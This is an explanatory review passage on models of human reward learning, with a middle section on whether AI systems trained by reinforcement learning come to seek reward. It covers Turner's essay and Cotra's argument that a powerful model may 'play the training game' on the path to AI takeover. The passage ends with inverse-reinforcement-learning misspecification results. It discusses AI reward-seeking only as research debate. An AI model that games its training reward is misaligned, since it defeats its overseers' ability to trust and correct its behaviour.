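In the bandit simulation by Collins described earlier, habit on its own did no better than chance, but with help from memory it formed around the better option. A simple memory on its own doesn't produce the best policy either. Suppose option A gives a point with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.2, so the best policy is to choose A every time. A learner that remembers only the last outcome from each option chooses the one that did better, or chooses at random if they tied. In the long run, it chooses A on 80% of trials.

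More generally, if A pays with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, an agent that relies on this memory chooses A on a proportion p of trials. The agent appears to have learned the odds, although it never calculates an average.

Choosing by habit means picking whichever option the person has chosen more often. Suppose a coin toss decides on each trial whether she chooses by memory or by habit. The memory favours A from early on, so the habit usually forms around A. She then chooses A on about 93% of trials, more than she would using either process alone, because the habit keeps her choosing A when it occasionally goes unrewarded.

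If early bad luck leads her to form a habit of choosing B, she will choose A on only about 37% of trials, and the habit will sustain itself. A reward learner who kept trying both options would eventually correct the mistake. In Collins's simulation, which had less rigid choices and lasted 50 trials, habit led to more choices of the better option when that option's odds were higher, as reward learning would.

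Memory and habit don't explain why people leave the gamble after a rare +10, because remembering the win favours the gamble and habit favours repeating the last choice. Collins found a different departure from the delta rule, in which people don't turn away from an action that has just failed.

### What a fitted learning rate may really measure

Researchers often fit a model with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, and many have found that people learn more from the good ones. A habit of repeating choices can make people appear to do this even when they learn equally from both. Suppose both options have an estimated value of 0.5, rewards are 1 or 0, and β = 5. A person who learns equally from wins and losses (α = 0.3) and has a perseveration bonus of κ = 0.5 repeats her choice with probability 0.78 after a win and 0.44 after a loss.

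A model without perseveration gives the same two probabilities if its learning rate is 0.5 for wins and 0.1 for losses. A researcher who used it would conclude that she learns five times as fast from wins as from losses. The researcher could discover the mistake from her later choices if the bonus applied only to the last choice, but perseveration that builds up over several choices is harder to distinguish from learning.

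*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) found this problem in published data from 20 people. In a model without perseveration, people seemed to learn faster from good outcomes than from bad ones (p = 0.03, a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations). When the model included perseveration that builds up gradually, the difference almost vanished (p = 0.88, about 0.03 standard deviations). A direct comparison between the models confirmed that the apparent bias had shrunk.

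Perseveration doesn't always explain the bias towards good outcomes. *Learning From Success or Failure?* (2020) examined a card game with 109 players, and the bias remained after controlling for repeated choices. It disappeared when the model let learning rates change during the game. But that model was better for 54 players and the simpler one for 55, so the data didn't settle whether the bias was real.

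Working memory causes a similar confusion, because a perfect memory of the last outcome is equivalent to a delta rule with a learning rate of 1. Someone might easily remember a set of two pictures but forget most of a set of six. A delta rule fitted separately to each set would give her a high learning rate for the two pictures and a low one for the six, even if her slow learning from reward had not changed. A researcher comparing children with adults, or patients with healthy people, could therefore mistake a difference in memory for a difference in reward learning.

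The set-size task helps separate memory and habit from reward learning because memory depends on the number of pictures and people can make two different mistakes. Most two-option tasks have only one wrong answer, so researchers cannot tell whether a person who errs is avoiding an earlier mistake.

### Brain signals that fit reward learning

Evidence that brains compute prediction errors usually comes from the activity of dopamine neurons, but Collins and Frank found related signals in people doing the set-size task. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people whose choices Collins later included in her 2025 analysis. About 230 milliseconds after a picture appeared, this activity began to reflect the value that a delta rule would have learned. Activity related to the number of pictures peaked later, at about 600 milliseconds.

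On trials where the value signal was stronger, the prediction-error signal after feedback was weaker, as expected if the prediction error is r − Q. The relationship was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it held after Collins and Frank controlled for the prediction error they had estimated from people's choices.

The prediction-error signal was larger when people had more pictures to learn. Memory may suppress reward learning when memory is working well, or it may supply part of the expectation of reward. Someone who remembers that C is right for the cat isn't surprised to be correct, so her prediction error is small even if her slow reward learning has hardly begun. In simulations, the signal faded faster in large sets if memory suppressed reward learning, and faster in small sets if memory supplied expectations.

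The recorded signal faded faster in small sets. Collins and Frank concluded that memory and reinforcement learning compete to make the choice but cooperate in learning. In their account, memory helps people choose well early on but leaves reinforcement learning with less to learn from.

Like the dopamine evidence, these signals don't show what drives the next choice. As people keep pressing the correct key, its learned value and the strength of the habit rise together, so a signal that correlates with one will tend to correlate with the other. Collins suggests that the prediction errors might be part of a more deliberate kind of learning, or that slow value learning might occur but have little influence on choices in this task.

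Measuring dopamine doesn't clearly separate working memory from slow reinforcement learning either. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 people on the set-size task and linked dopamine to both processes. Participants whose brains could make more dopamine in part of the striatum were more accurate.

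### Response times and a later test

No direct rebuttal of Collins seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but some research from that year supports slow learning from rewards. In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with memory and a reward learner to the choices and response times of 87 healthy people in the set-size task. In large sets, people's responses sped up gradually, as one would expect if a slow process were strengthening the correct answers. Without the reward learner, the model was too slow and no longer matched people's accuracy.

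After the learning blocks, the same people saw pairs of pictures from different blocks and had to choose the one that had earned more rewards. They got no feedback, and too much time had passed for working memory to help much. Bera and colleagues predicted these choices from the values their model had learned earlier, without fitting it to the test data. The model underestimated accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on average. A model fitted only to choices overestimated it by 4.9 points because its learning rate was too high.

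The test suggests that people retain something about past rewards that a habit formed purely without regard to outcomes would not store. But it measured people's knowledge of which picture had earned more reward, not of which key to press. A person could know that the cat had often earned rewards while a habit still determined which key she pressed when she saw it.

The response times are also ambiguous, because a growing habit could make people faster too. Bera and colleagues did not compare their model with one that included a habit. In their model, people learned only about a tenth as much from mistakes as from correct answers, so the model is much closer to Collins's account than an ordinary delta rule is.

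Their results also show that conclusions about learning can depend on the model. An analysis of choices alone had found no difference in slow learning between the healthy group and 67 people with schizophrenia. When Bera and colleagues added response times, the estimated learning rate was 0.0045 for the patients and 0.0073 for the healthy group.

### Whether the result extends to other tasks

Collins considers whether truthful feedback leads people to switch off reward learning in her task, but thinks this unlikely because researchers usually assume that such learning runs in the background without deliberate control. She also notes that Eckstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about memory from the four-option task with drifting payoffs.

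A different kind of task, however, gives fairly strong evidence of automatic learning from reward. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two coloured options, one on each side of a screen. The chance of a reward depended on the colour, and the computer assigned the colours to sides at random. The researchers told people that the side didn't matter, and everyone had to get a perfect score on a quiz about the rules before starting.

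In the first experiment, with 504 people, the key trials offered two colours that had not appeared on the previous trial, so what people had just learned about colours could not help them. People were still about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side again if it had just brought a reward. In another experiment, the effect persisted over three days of practice.

A habit that took no account of outcomes couldn't produce this difference. Working memory is also an unlikely explanation, because people knew that the side was irrelevant, and those with less working memory capacity showed a stronger effect. Ben-Artzi and colleagues also modeled perseveration separately, so a general tendency to repeat or switch sides doesn't explain the result.

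But a habit that grows more after a reward than after a failure, as Collins's best-fitting model allows, would also bring people back to a rewarded side more often. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that a failure makes people less likely to choose a side than if they had not chosen it. That would be hard to show in this task, because people tended to switch sides anyway.

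## Whether people who switch after a win are still reinforcement learners

Calling people reinforcement learners can mean that their brains compute reward prediction errors, that they choose using stored values that rewards update, or that they act to maximize reward. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. The tendency to leave a gamble that has just paid +10 is evidence against the claim about stored values but is barely relevant to the other two.

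### What would count against each claim

The claim about the brain is that certain neurons carry the prediction error, so evidence against it has to come from neurons. The claim would be in doubt if their activity didn't follow r − Q(a), or if activating them had no effect on learning. Shteingart and Loewenstein (2014), in *Reinforcement learning and human behavior*, cite an experiment in which activating dopamine neurons with light was enough to make mice learn an action. But they also list results that fit the claim less well. Dopamine neurons can fire more after surprisingly bad outcomes as well as surprisingly good ones, and their activity also follows other things, such as uncertainty.

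A cell that fires more after a bad surprise might signal the size of the surprise. It does not signal r − Q(a), which is negative at that point. *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* treats the signed error and its size as separate influences, and cites earlier work by the same group in which the size of the error at the time of the reward improved memory but its direction did not. A brain that computes both could use the signed error to learn that the gamble is good and the size of the error to prompt a switch. Switching after a +10 is therefore no evidence against prediction errors in the brain.

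Timing may be a bigger problem. *The Brain May Learn More from Rare Events than from Repetition*, an article from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that how animals learn to predict a reward depends on the time between rewards, not just on how often a cue and a reward occur together. A delta rule that updates once per pairing has no term for elapsed time.

The claim about stored values is about choices, so the +10 result is the right kind of evidence against it, as are experiments in which a reward loses its value. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and researchers then let it eat its fill. Its stored value for pressing is still high, because it hasn't pressed the lever since it stopped being hungry. According to Shteingart and Loewenstein, intensively trained animals carry on much as before, as a stored value would predict, but moderately trained ones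 change their behaviour at once. The moderately trained animals seem to work out what pressing is worth from what they know about its result. Computer scientists call this model-based reinforcement learning, so the animals still fit the theory, even though the finding counts against simple stored values.

Some theorists would drop stored values altogether. Mongillo, Shteingart and Loewenstein (2014), in *The misbehavior of reinforcement learning*, set the usual view against one that doubts whether it applies to many real-life situations. One alternative is a learner that adjusts its choice probabilities directly. In a simple version, a single number h measures the person's leaning towards the risky option. After a risky choice, h changes by

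η(r − average payoff)(1 − P)

where η (eta) is the step size and P is the probability with which she chose that option. If she starts at P = 0.5, with η = 0.2 and an average payoff of 0.1, her probability of gambling again is 0.73 after a +10 and 0.47 after a −1. Getting rid of the values doesn't get rid of the wrong prediction. The +10 result is a problem for any learner in which a reward directly strengthens the choice that produced it.

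Evidence against the claim that people act to get the most reward is much harder to find, because people would have to pass up rewards they knew how to get. The students didn't know the odds, and leaving the gamble lowered their earnings by an average of 0.1 points per trial. Taking the safe option on three-quarters of 100 trials lost them about 7.5 points, less than a single win. In the fourfold pattern, switching after a rare payoff raises expected earnings in two cases (a forgone +10 and an obtained −10) and lowers them by the same amount in the other two.

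Even a large loss of earnings wouldn't settle whether people who switch after a win are reinforcement learners, because people can aim at reward and be bad at getting it, or want something besides points. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx says that whatever serves as reward in people should be simple enough to be an innate learning signal and should also be something a person is trying to achieve. Perhaps nothing meets both demands, in which case people could learn from one thing and pursue another.

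### The argument that switching refutes reinforcement learning

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. In a reinforcement-learning model, a better payoff makes a person more likely to repeat the choice that produced it.
2. People repeated the risky choice less often after +10 than after −1.
3. Nothing else that matters to the next choice differed between the two cases.
4. Therefore people are not reinforcement learners.

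The premise that a win makes a learner more likely to repeat its choice is true of the delta rule with softmax and of the learner that adjusts its choice probabilities directly, but not of everything that computer scientists call reinforcement learning. In the general theory, an action's value depends on the state of the world, so the best action can change when the state does.

People probably do switch after a win, but only when the win is a rare, large gain and both payoffs are visible. Neither Nevo and Erev's experiments nor the 2025 replication settled this. In 2014, Shteingart and Loewenstein listed the finding as difficult to explain with reinforcement-learning models. They also cited a study of a four-option gambling task in which a win-stay, lose-shift rule described half the participants better than reinforcement-learning models did. People switch after a win in the first finding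 but stay in the second, and Shteingart and Loewenstein count that inconsistency as a separate challenge.

The third premise is the weak one. Random payoffs made the two cases alike beforehand, but afterwards one player knows she has just won and the other that she has just lost. If they believe the gamble behaves differently after a win, they no longer face the same choice.

The conclusion is also too broad. Even if every premise were true, the argument would refute only the claim about stored values, and only for this kind of payoff.

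### A learner who thinks the last payoff matters

The experimenter sees a bandit task as having one state and two actions, but Shteingart and Loewenstein point out that a participant could see it in endless other ways. She may think that her last choice or reward changes what happens next, or that she is playing against someone trying to guess her move. They cite evidence that people do bring such ideas to the task. Instructions that were unrelated to the payoffs, but could change how many states people thought there were, considerably affected their choices.

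A learner who keeps a separate value for gambling in each situation can leave after a win while following the delta rule exactly. The payoff updates the value for the situation in which she made the choice, but her next choice depends on the value for the situation she is in now. If she gambles after a loss and wins 10, her estimate for "gambling after a loss" rises and her estimate for "gambling after a win" stays the same. She has now just won, so she uses the second estimate, and she leaves if it is low. If a win really does lower the next payoff, as when a flower needs time to refill after a visit, she also earns more by leaving.

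In the laboratory gamble, each payoff is independent of the last, so leaving after a win gains nothing. But a very small mistake about the odds is enough to make leaving seem worthwhile. The gamble beats the sure 0 only if the chance of a +10 is above 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and the true chance is 10%. If a player believes that a win lowers the chance to 9%, leaving is the right choice given that belief.

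The fourfold pattern is harder for this account to explain, because a general belief that wins don't come twice in a row can't produce it. People would have to believe something like "it won't pay *me* twice in a row", which might make sense if they imagine an opponent. The model then needs four situations, one for each combination of the last choice (risky or safe) and the gamble's last payoff (+10 or −1). With suitable starting values, it can reproduce all four switching rates in the gain problem.

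Experience ought to correct those starting values, because gambling is worth 0.1 in all four situations. The original experiment was too short for that. A typical student received +10 two or three times, and with a learning rate of 0.3 a starting value still has 34% to 49% of its weight after that many updates. After 20 updates it has less than 0.1%. At the students' rate of gambling, 20 obtained wins would take about 800 trials. If people still left more often after a +10 by then, a mistaken starting belief would be a poor explanation, unless they learned very slowly. (With a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value would still have 12% of its weight.)

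A quicker test would let participants draw each payoff themselves from a bag of ten balls, putting the ball back each time. The switching should mostly disappear if it comes from beliefs about hidden states, but remain if surprise itself makes people reconsider. Plonsky and Erev think that people search for patterns, but they kept a separate surprise rule in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, so they evidently didn't expect pattern search to explain everything.

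### Whether anything could refute the whole family

The four-situation model fits the four rates because it has four adjustable starting values. If a modeller let the state include everything that has happened so far, no situation would recur and every choice would have its own starting value. The model would then fit any behaviour but predict none. Exploration bonuses are just as flexible. If the bonus for trying the other option grew with surprise, the model would reproduce the switching by construction.

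Nothing can refute reinforcement learning if the term covers every model with states, memory and bonuses of any kind. Used that broadly, it is a language for writing models. Results can still count against individual models. For example, Sumiya and Katahira's model can't produce negative recency in the +10 gamble within the limits they set, so finding it there counts against the model.

Researchers can also refute large groups of models at once. Eckstein and colleagues' free update rule did not match an unrestricted network. In that task, this is strong evidence against every model that only combines the latest reward with one old value per option, including models nobody has written down.

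In a fair test of a richer model, researchers would state in advance what the states are, where the values start, how any bonus works and which parameter values they allow. They would then fit the model to one group of people and predict the choices of another, preferably with changed payoffs. The four-situation model was built to match four rates, so matching them is no evidence for it. Correctly predicting, with the same settings, what happens when the +10 comes one time in twenty would be good evidence.

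The scoring should treat choices made right after an obtained gain separately, and it should give credit for predicting the size of the effect, not just its direction. Rival models should also have comparable flexibility, including a perseveration term.

### From human learning to what AI systems will want

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, and some writers treat people as a precedent for what these systems will want. They reason that if people were trained by reward but mostly want other things, AI systems may also come to want other things.

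The best-known version of this argument is in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that training won't generally produce one. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends, and the taste releases reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person doesn't automatically come to pursue reward.

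He applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever made the robot recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button exists, but nothing has strengthened a wish to have the button pressed.

Turner considers two objections. The first is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. He replies that those proofs assume conditions, such as exhaustive exploration, that the real world doesn't meet. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a drug on the other side of the world. The second objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. He adds that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies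 reward, such as reaching a goal.

Turner concedes that some of the evidence from humans goes against his view. He says that some people value reward strongly and many value it weakly, and he calls this the best remaining evidence that trained agents might value reward too. He also guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

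Turner's argument from people requires that a reward signal in the brain shapes what people come to want, and that people don't aim mainly at reward. It doesn't require the delta rule to predict their next choice, so the +10 result does little to weaken it. The result may not even conflict with his account, because a student who gambled because they thought a win was due could have that thought strengthened by the win and still leave straight afterwards. As with hidden states, the account predicts little about the next choice until someone specifies what the reward strengthens.

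Critics have disputed how much the human case proves. In an online exchange, a defender of the analogy argued that people learn by reinforcement and care about the outside world, which is more likely if reinforcement tends to make learners care about such things. A sceptic replied that evolution had other ways to make people care about the outside world, so they might well care about it even if reinforcement learners usually sought reward. If there is an 80% chance that people would care anyway, the observation can multiply the odds in favour of Turner's view by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise an even chance to 56%. The defender guessed 20%, which makes the limit 5, so an even chance could rise to 83%.

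The two sides therefore mostly disagree about how a creature that sought only reward would have fared under natural selection. Such a creature might feed its children because doing so felt good, and be about as fit as one that loved them. It would be less likely to die for them, though, because it would get no reward after death. The sceptic also doubted that human learning is just reinforcement by a reward circuit, which weakens the analogy regardless of what natural selection would have favoured.

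Other critics dispute the conclusion about machines. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad. An agent that models its world can plan towards reward, much as the moderately trained rat stops pressing for food it no longer wants. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust the agent's choices directly, without such a model. This limit may not exclude planners, because training by those methods could itself produce an agent that plans. Anyone who cites people as learners that do pursue reward relies on the claim that people act to maximize it, which the switching experiments support least directly.

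*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts narrower versions of Turner's two main claims. As its title suggests, the people who build these systems may aim for high reward even if the systems don't.

The case for expecting reward-seeking machines does not need evidence about people. The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, by Ajeya Cotra, discuss whether a powerful model would "play the training game", which means doing whatever earns the most reward in training. Cotra argues that anyone who expects it not to is claiming to know a particular way in which the training method consistently falls short of the best result. This argument does not depend on the three claims about people or on the +10 gamble.

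The analogy is weakest for language models. A child comes to love her friends years before she learns that the brain has a reward system, so early rewards can't strengthen any plan to get more reward as such. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have such plans, which rewards could then strengthen. Turner notes in his essay that starting from a trained language model matters in ways he had not yet analysed.

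## What goes wrong when values are inferred from such choices

Economists and computer scientists often infer what people want from what they choose. This value inference requires a model of how wants lead to choices. Suppose the model assumes that people return to whatever has just pleased them. If some people leave a gamble because it has just paid +10, the observer may conclude that they dislike winning.

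### From choices back to wants

The observer assumes a rule that turns any set of wants into a probability for each option, then looks for the wants that would have made the actual choices most likely. Inverse reinforcement learning represents wants as a reward function, which gives every outcome a number.

The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better options. It is the softmax rule with the person's current estimate of an option's value replaced by Q*(a), the option's true value to her. If she picks tea over coffee three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 1.10. Under this rule, tea is therefore worth 1.10/β more to her than coffee.

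The rule assumes that people already know what each option offers, which causes trouble with the +10 gamble. Nevo and Erev's students took it on roughly a quarter of trials, which is a log-odds of −1.10. Suppose that 0 is worth 0 to them, −1 is worth −1, and +10 has an unknown worth u. The observer then solves

β(0.1u − 0.9) = −1.10

With β = 1, u is about −2, so winning ten points seems worse than losing one. With β = 5, u is 6.8, and it stays below 9 however large β is. The observer has mistaken the students' limited experience of a rare event for a lack of interest in it.

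A variant for people who are still learning replaces Q*(a) with the estimate the delta rule would have produced from the payoffs so far, using an unknown worth u(x) in place of each payoff x. This is fairer to the students, because a run of losses can now explain why a student avoids the gamble. But it also assumes that a payoff she likes makes her more likely to repeat the choice.

### Opposite answers from the same people

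After taking the gamble, the students repeated the choice 79% of the time if it paid −1 and 60% of the time if it paid +10. That is a fall in log-odds from 1.32 to 0.41, a change of −0.92. With a delta rule and softmax, the payoff affects the next choice only through the estimated value, so

change in log-odds = αβ[u(+10) − u(−1)]

Since α and β are positive, the observer has to conclude that the students preferred −1 to +10, by about 3 points if α = 0.3 and β = 1.

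Inferring values from the forgone payoffs gives the opposite result. After taking the sure 0, students switched to the gamble 6% of the time when it would have paid −1 and 23% of the time when it would have paid +10. The log-odds of switching rose by 1.54, so the same formula makes +10 worth about 5 points more than −1.

The calculation assumes that the students' estimates were the same on average before a +10 and before a −1, which the random payoffs ensure. It also treats the averages as if they came from a single person, and assumes that α, β and u are the same for payoffs she received and payoffs she only saw. Learning less from forgone payoffs would change the size of the second answer but not its sign. A constant tendency to repeat the last choice cancels out when the observer subtracts one log-odds from the other. The contradiction would disappear if the students who gambled disliked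 winning and those who played safe liked it, but that is hard to believe.

An observer who ignored what the students had just chosen would get a single estimate of how they felt about winning, but whether it was positive or negative would depend on how often they gambled. Obtaining a +10 lowered the chance of choosing the gamble next by 19 percentage points, and missing one by not gambling raised it by 17. The students would seem to like winning if they gambled on fewer than about 47% of trials, and to dislike it if they gambled more often but switched at the same rates.

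A surprise term removes the contradiction. Let v be the effect of the payoff's worth, αβ[u(+10) − u(−1)], and let s be the extra push to switch after a +10, whether the person received it or missed it. Then

v − s = −0.92 for obtained payoffs

v + s = +1.54 for forgone payoffs

The solution is v = 0.31 and s = 1.23. With these values, the students now prefer +10 to −1, and surprise explains why they left after getting +10. The table repeats the calculation for the mirror-image gamble and for Horowitz and Plonsky's 2025 replication, comparing the rare payoff with the common one in each case.

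| Experiment and gamble | Change, obtained | Change, forgone | Worth of rare payoff (v) | Push to switch (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and Erev, +10 or −1 | −0.92 | +1.54 | +0.31 | 1.23 |
| Nevo and Erev, −10 or +1 | −0.86 | +0.52 | −0.17 | 0.69 |
| Horowitz and Plonsky, +10 or −1 | −0.79 | +0.93 | +0.07 | 0.86 |
| Horowitz and Plonsky, −10 or +1 | −0.56 | +0.40 | −0.08 | 0.48 |

Two unknowns can always fit two numbers, so no single row tests the surprise term. But in all four rows v has the sensible sign, positive for a rare gain and negative for a rare loss, which the algebra does not require. This is modest support, because some values are close to zero and even the 0.31 has a standard error of at least 0.12.

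The observer also has to get the size of the surprise term right. Suppose the observer estimated s = 1.23 from the students' gain problem and used it for their loss problem. The obtained payoffs would then imply that −10 was better than +1 (v = 0.37), and the forgone payoffs would imply that it was worse (v = −0.71), so they would contradict each other again. I-SAW, the model in which surprise makes people reconsider, doesn't help, because its measure of surprise is the same for a gamble and its mirror image.

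### Why behaviour alone can't settle what people want

A student who values every point at face value but thinks the gamble won't pay *her* twice in a row could switch at the same rates, so the surprise term isn't the only possible explanation for these choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general.

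One model describes a person by a reward function R, which specifies what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer knows her behaviour perfectly and looks for pairs of p and R that would produce it. For any behaviour, every reward function belongs to such a pair, because p can ignore R and always produce the observed behaviour. So without assumptions about the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function.

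This could lead a helper acting on her behalf to serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Under this theorem, for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Regret is the gap between what the helper achieves and the best it could have achieved. For example, a helper that must press one of two buttons without knowing which she wants can toss a coin. Its average regret is then half what it would be if it always pressed the wrong button.

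A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the wants together, and they show that three absurd explanations come close to being the simplest. For the students, these would be:

- They want nothing, and this is just how they behave.
- They want to do exactly what they do, including leaving after a win.
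- They want the exact opposite of what they do, and always choose what they want least.

Each explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation must contain. Reversing both the wants and the planner also barely changes the length of the explanation. In the worked example, someone who likes winning and has a positive β makes the same choices as someone who hates winning and has a negative β. Most people would dismiss the second description at once because of what they already believe about people.

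The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their claim only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They prove that the absurd explanations are nearly as short as any other, but only conjecture that a sensible explanation must be noticeably longer. They support the conjecture by arguing that a full account of human biases would need a lot of detail and that people often disagree about what is rational.

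Inference becomes possible again if the observer adds normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about what others want. The observer could also ask the students whether they would rather have +10 or −1, but taking their answer at face value would itself be a normative assumption.

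### Which mistakes in the rule are harmless

In practice every observer assumes some rule linking a person's values to their choices, and the rule is always partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors don't matter. They suppose the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that exactly reproduces the behaviour under the assumed rule, then ask whether that function agrees with the person's real one.

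A reward function inferred from a person's choices can agree with her true reward function in a weaker sense, if both make the same behaviour best, or in a stronger sense, if both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. The weaker sense is enough only if her first choice will always be available, because otherwise the ranking of the alternatives matters.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to identify the best behaviour if, in every situation, the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. The guarantee fails if she breaks this condition, but she doesn't have to follow the exponential rule that the observer assumes. To get the full ranking of behaviours right, the observer can be wrong only about β, which sets how strongly the person favours better actions.

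Inference fails more easily under other rules. An observer who assumes that people always choose optimally has no protection against any error in that assumption, and can't recover the full ranking even when it is true. Under a third common rule, maximal causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. An observer who uses this rule and makes an error can still recover the ranking only if the error is limited to the weight of that bonus.

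By these standards, whether leaving after a win is harmless depends on how an observer groups the choices. Imagine someone who takes the better of two options on 70% of trials but leaves it briefly after each jackpot. An observer who looks only at her overall rate will correctly conclude that she prefers it, but will probably underestimate how much. An observer who treats "just after a jackpot" as a separate situation will see her leave more often than not, and conclude that she prefers the other option at that point. In the +10 gamble, even the overall rate leads to the wrong conclusion, because the students took the better option only about a quarter of the time.

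### How small errors become large ones

These results only sort reward functions into those that agree and those that don't, so a small difference counts the same as a large one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate therefore measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all behaviour identically. They found that very small errors in the assumed rule for how people choose can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

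For any given distance below 1, even an arbitrarily small error in the observed choice probabilities can put the inferred reward function farther than that from the true one. This result holds for any rule under which choices change smoothly with wants, including Boltzmann rationality, provided the observer hasn't ruled out too many reward functions in advance.

A small error can reverse the inferred preference of a person who is close to indifferent. With β = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough. The observer can't tell this person, who hardly cares which option they get, from someone with strong wants and a very low β, who would behave the same way but to whom the mistake would matter more.

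A similar result holds for the discount rate γ, which is how much of its value a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. Suppose a person gets a bonus for entering a situation and loses it, adjusted for the delay, on leaving. The gain and loss cancel at exactly one discount rate, so at that rate the bonus doesn't affect her behaviour and the observer can't detect it. If they cancel at γ = 0.98 but the true rate is 0.97, a bonus of 1,000 gives her a net gain of about 10 points. Because the bonus can be any size, a small error in γ can leave a large net gain. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is even slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards.

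They prove the same for errors about how actions change the world. The discount result doesn't affect the +10 gamble if the observer treats it as one situation that never changes, because no choice then leads to a different situation. But if a student thinks that a win makes the next win less likely, an observer who doesn't know this is wrong about how the student thinks the gamble works, which is an error of the second kind.

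### When better models do give better answers

All of these are worst cases. An earlier paper, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), gives more hopeful results for typical cases, but it first presents a worst case for tasks in which people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions and any rule the observer assumes, it is possible to construct a person who follows almost the same rule and is likely to produce those actions, but whose wants are very different from the ones the observer infers. The squared error in the inferred wants exceeds half its largest possible value.

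In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer whether she likes high or low numbers. She follows the rule the observer assumes, except that if she likes low numbers, she also greatly overvalues a very narrow range of numbers right next to 1. When this leads her to pick 1, the observer concludes that she likes high numbers, which is the opposite of the truth. The range is so narrow that her choice probabilities as a whole barely differ from the rule.

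Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have biases at exactly the points that mislead the observer. They then prove that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in wants ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the true and assumed rules

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the situations the person meets. If the conditions hold, the limit on the error shrinks as the model of the person improves.

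The proof requires that only one reward function fits the data best. Strong log-concavity gives the constant c. It means that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least a set amount as the reward changes. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will never make her switch to vanilla.

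Surprise can break this condition. Suppose a person who expects nothing receives a payoff worth x, and her log-odds of repeating the choice are

0.1x − 1.5x/(x + 1)

The first term is the attraction of the payoff, and the second is a push to switch that grows with surprise but levels off. With these invented numbers, she repeats the choice 50% of the time when the payoff x is 0, 31% when it is 2, 41% when it is 10 and 64% when it is 20. As the payoff rises, she becomes less likely to repeat the choice and then more likely, which log-concavity rules out. An observer who knows this formula and sees her repeat the choice 41% of the time still can't tell whether the payoff was worth 10 to her or about 0.36.

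Hong and colleagues also tested their argument in simulations. In small grid worlds, they varied how far the simulated person underestimated chance or neglected the future. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, they varied how much the simulated player had practised. The error in the inferred wants generally fell as the player's behaviour got closer to what the observer assumed.

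They then collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the observer inferred the position of the landing pad more accurately. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the observer had only one number to infer, the program averaged over ten people, and the final model was the same program that had produced the data.

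Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor measure, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank behaviour in opposite orders. They add that more than one reward function usually fits the data equally well. They also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds.

The two papers seem to disagree most about the discount rate, γ, but both of their results can be true. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in γ changes behaviour by a limited amount, while Skalse and Abate prove that it can make the inference badly wrong. The results differ because Hong and colleagues consider a few unknown numbers that the data can determine, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function.

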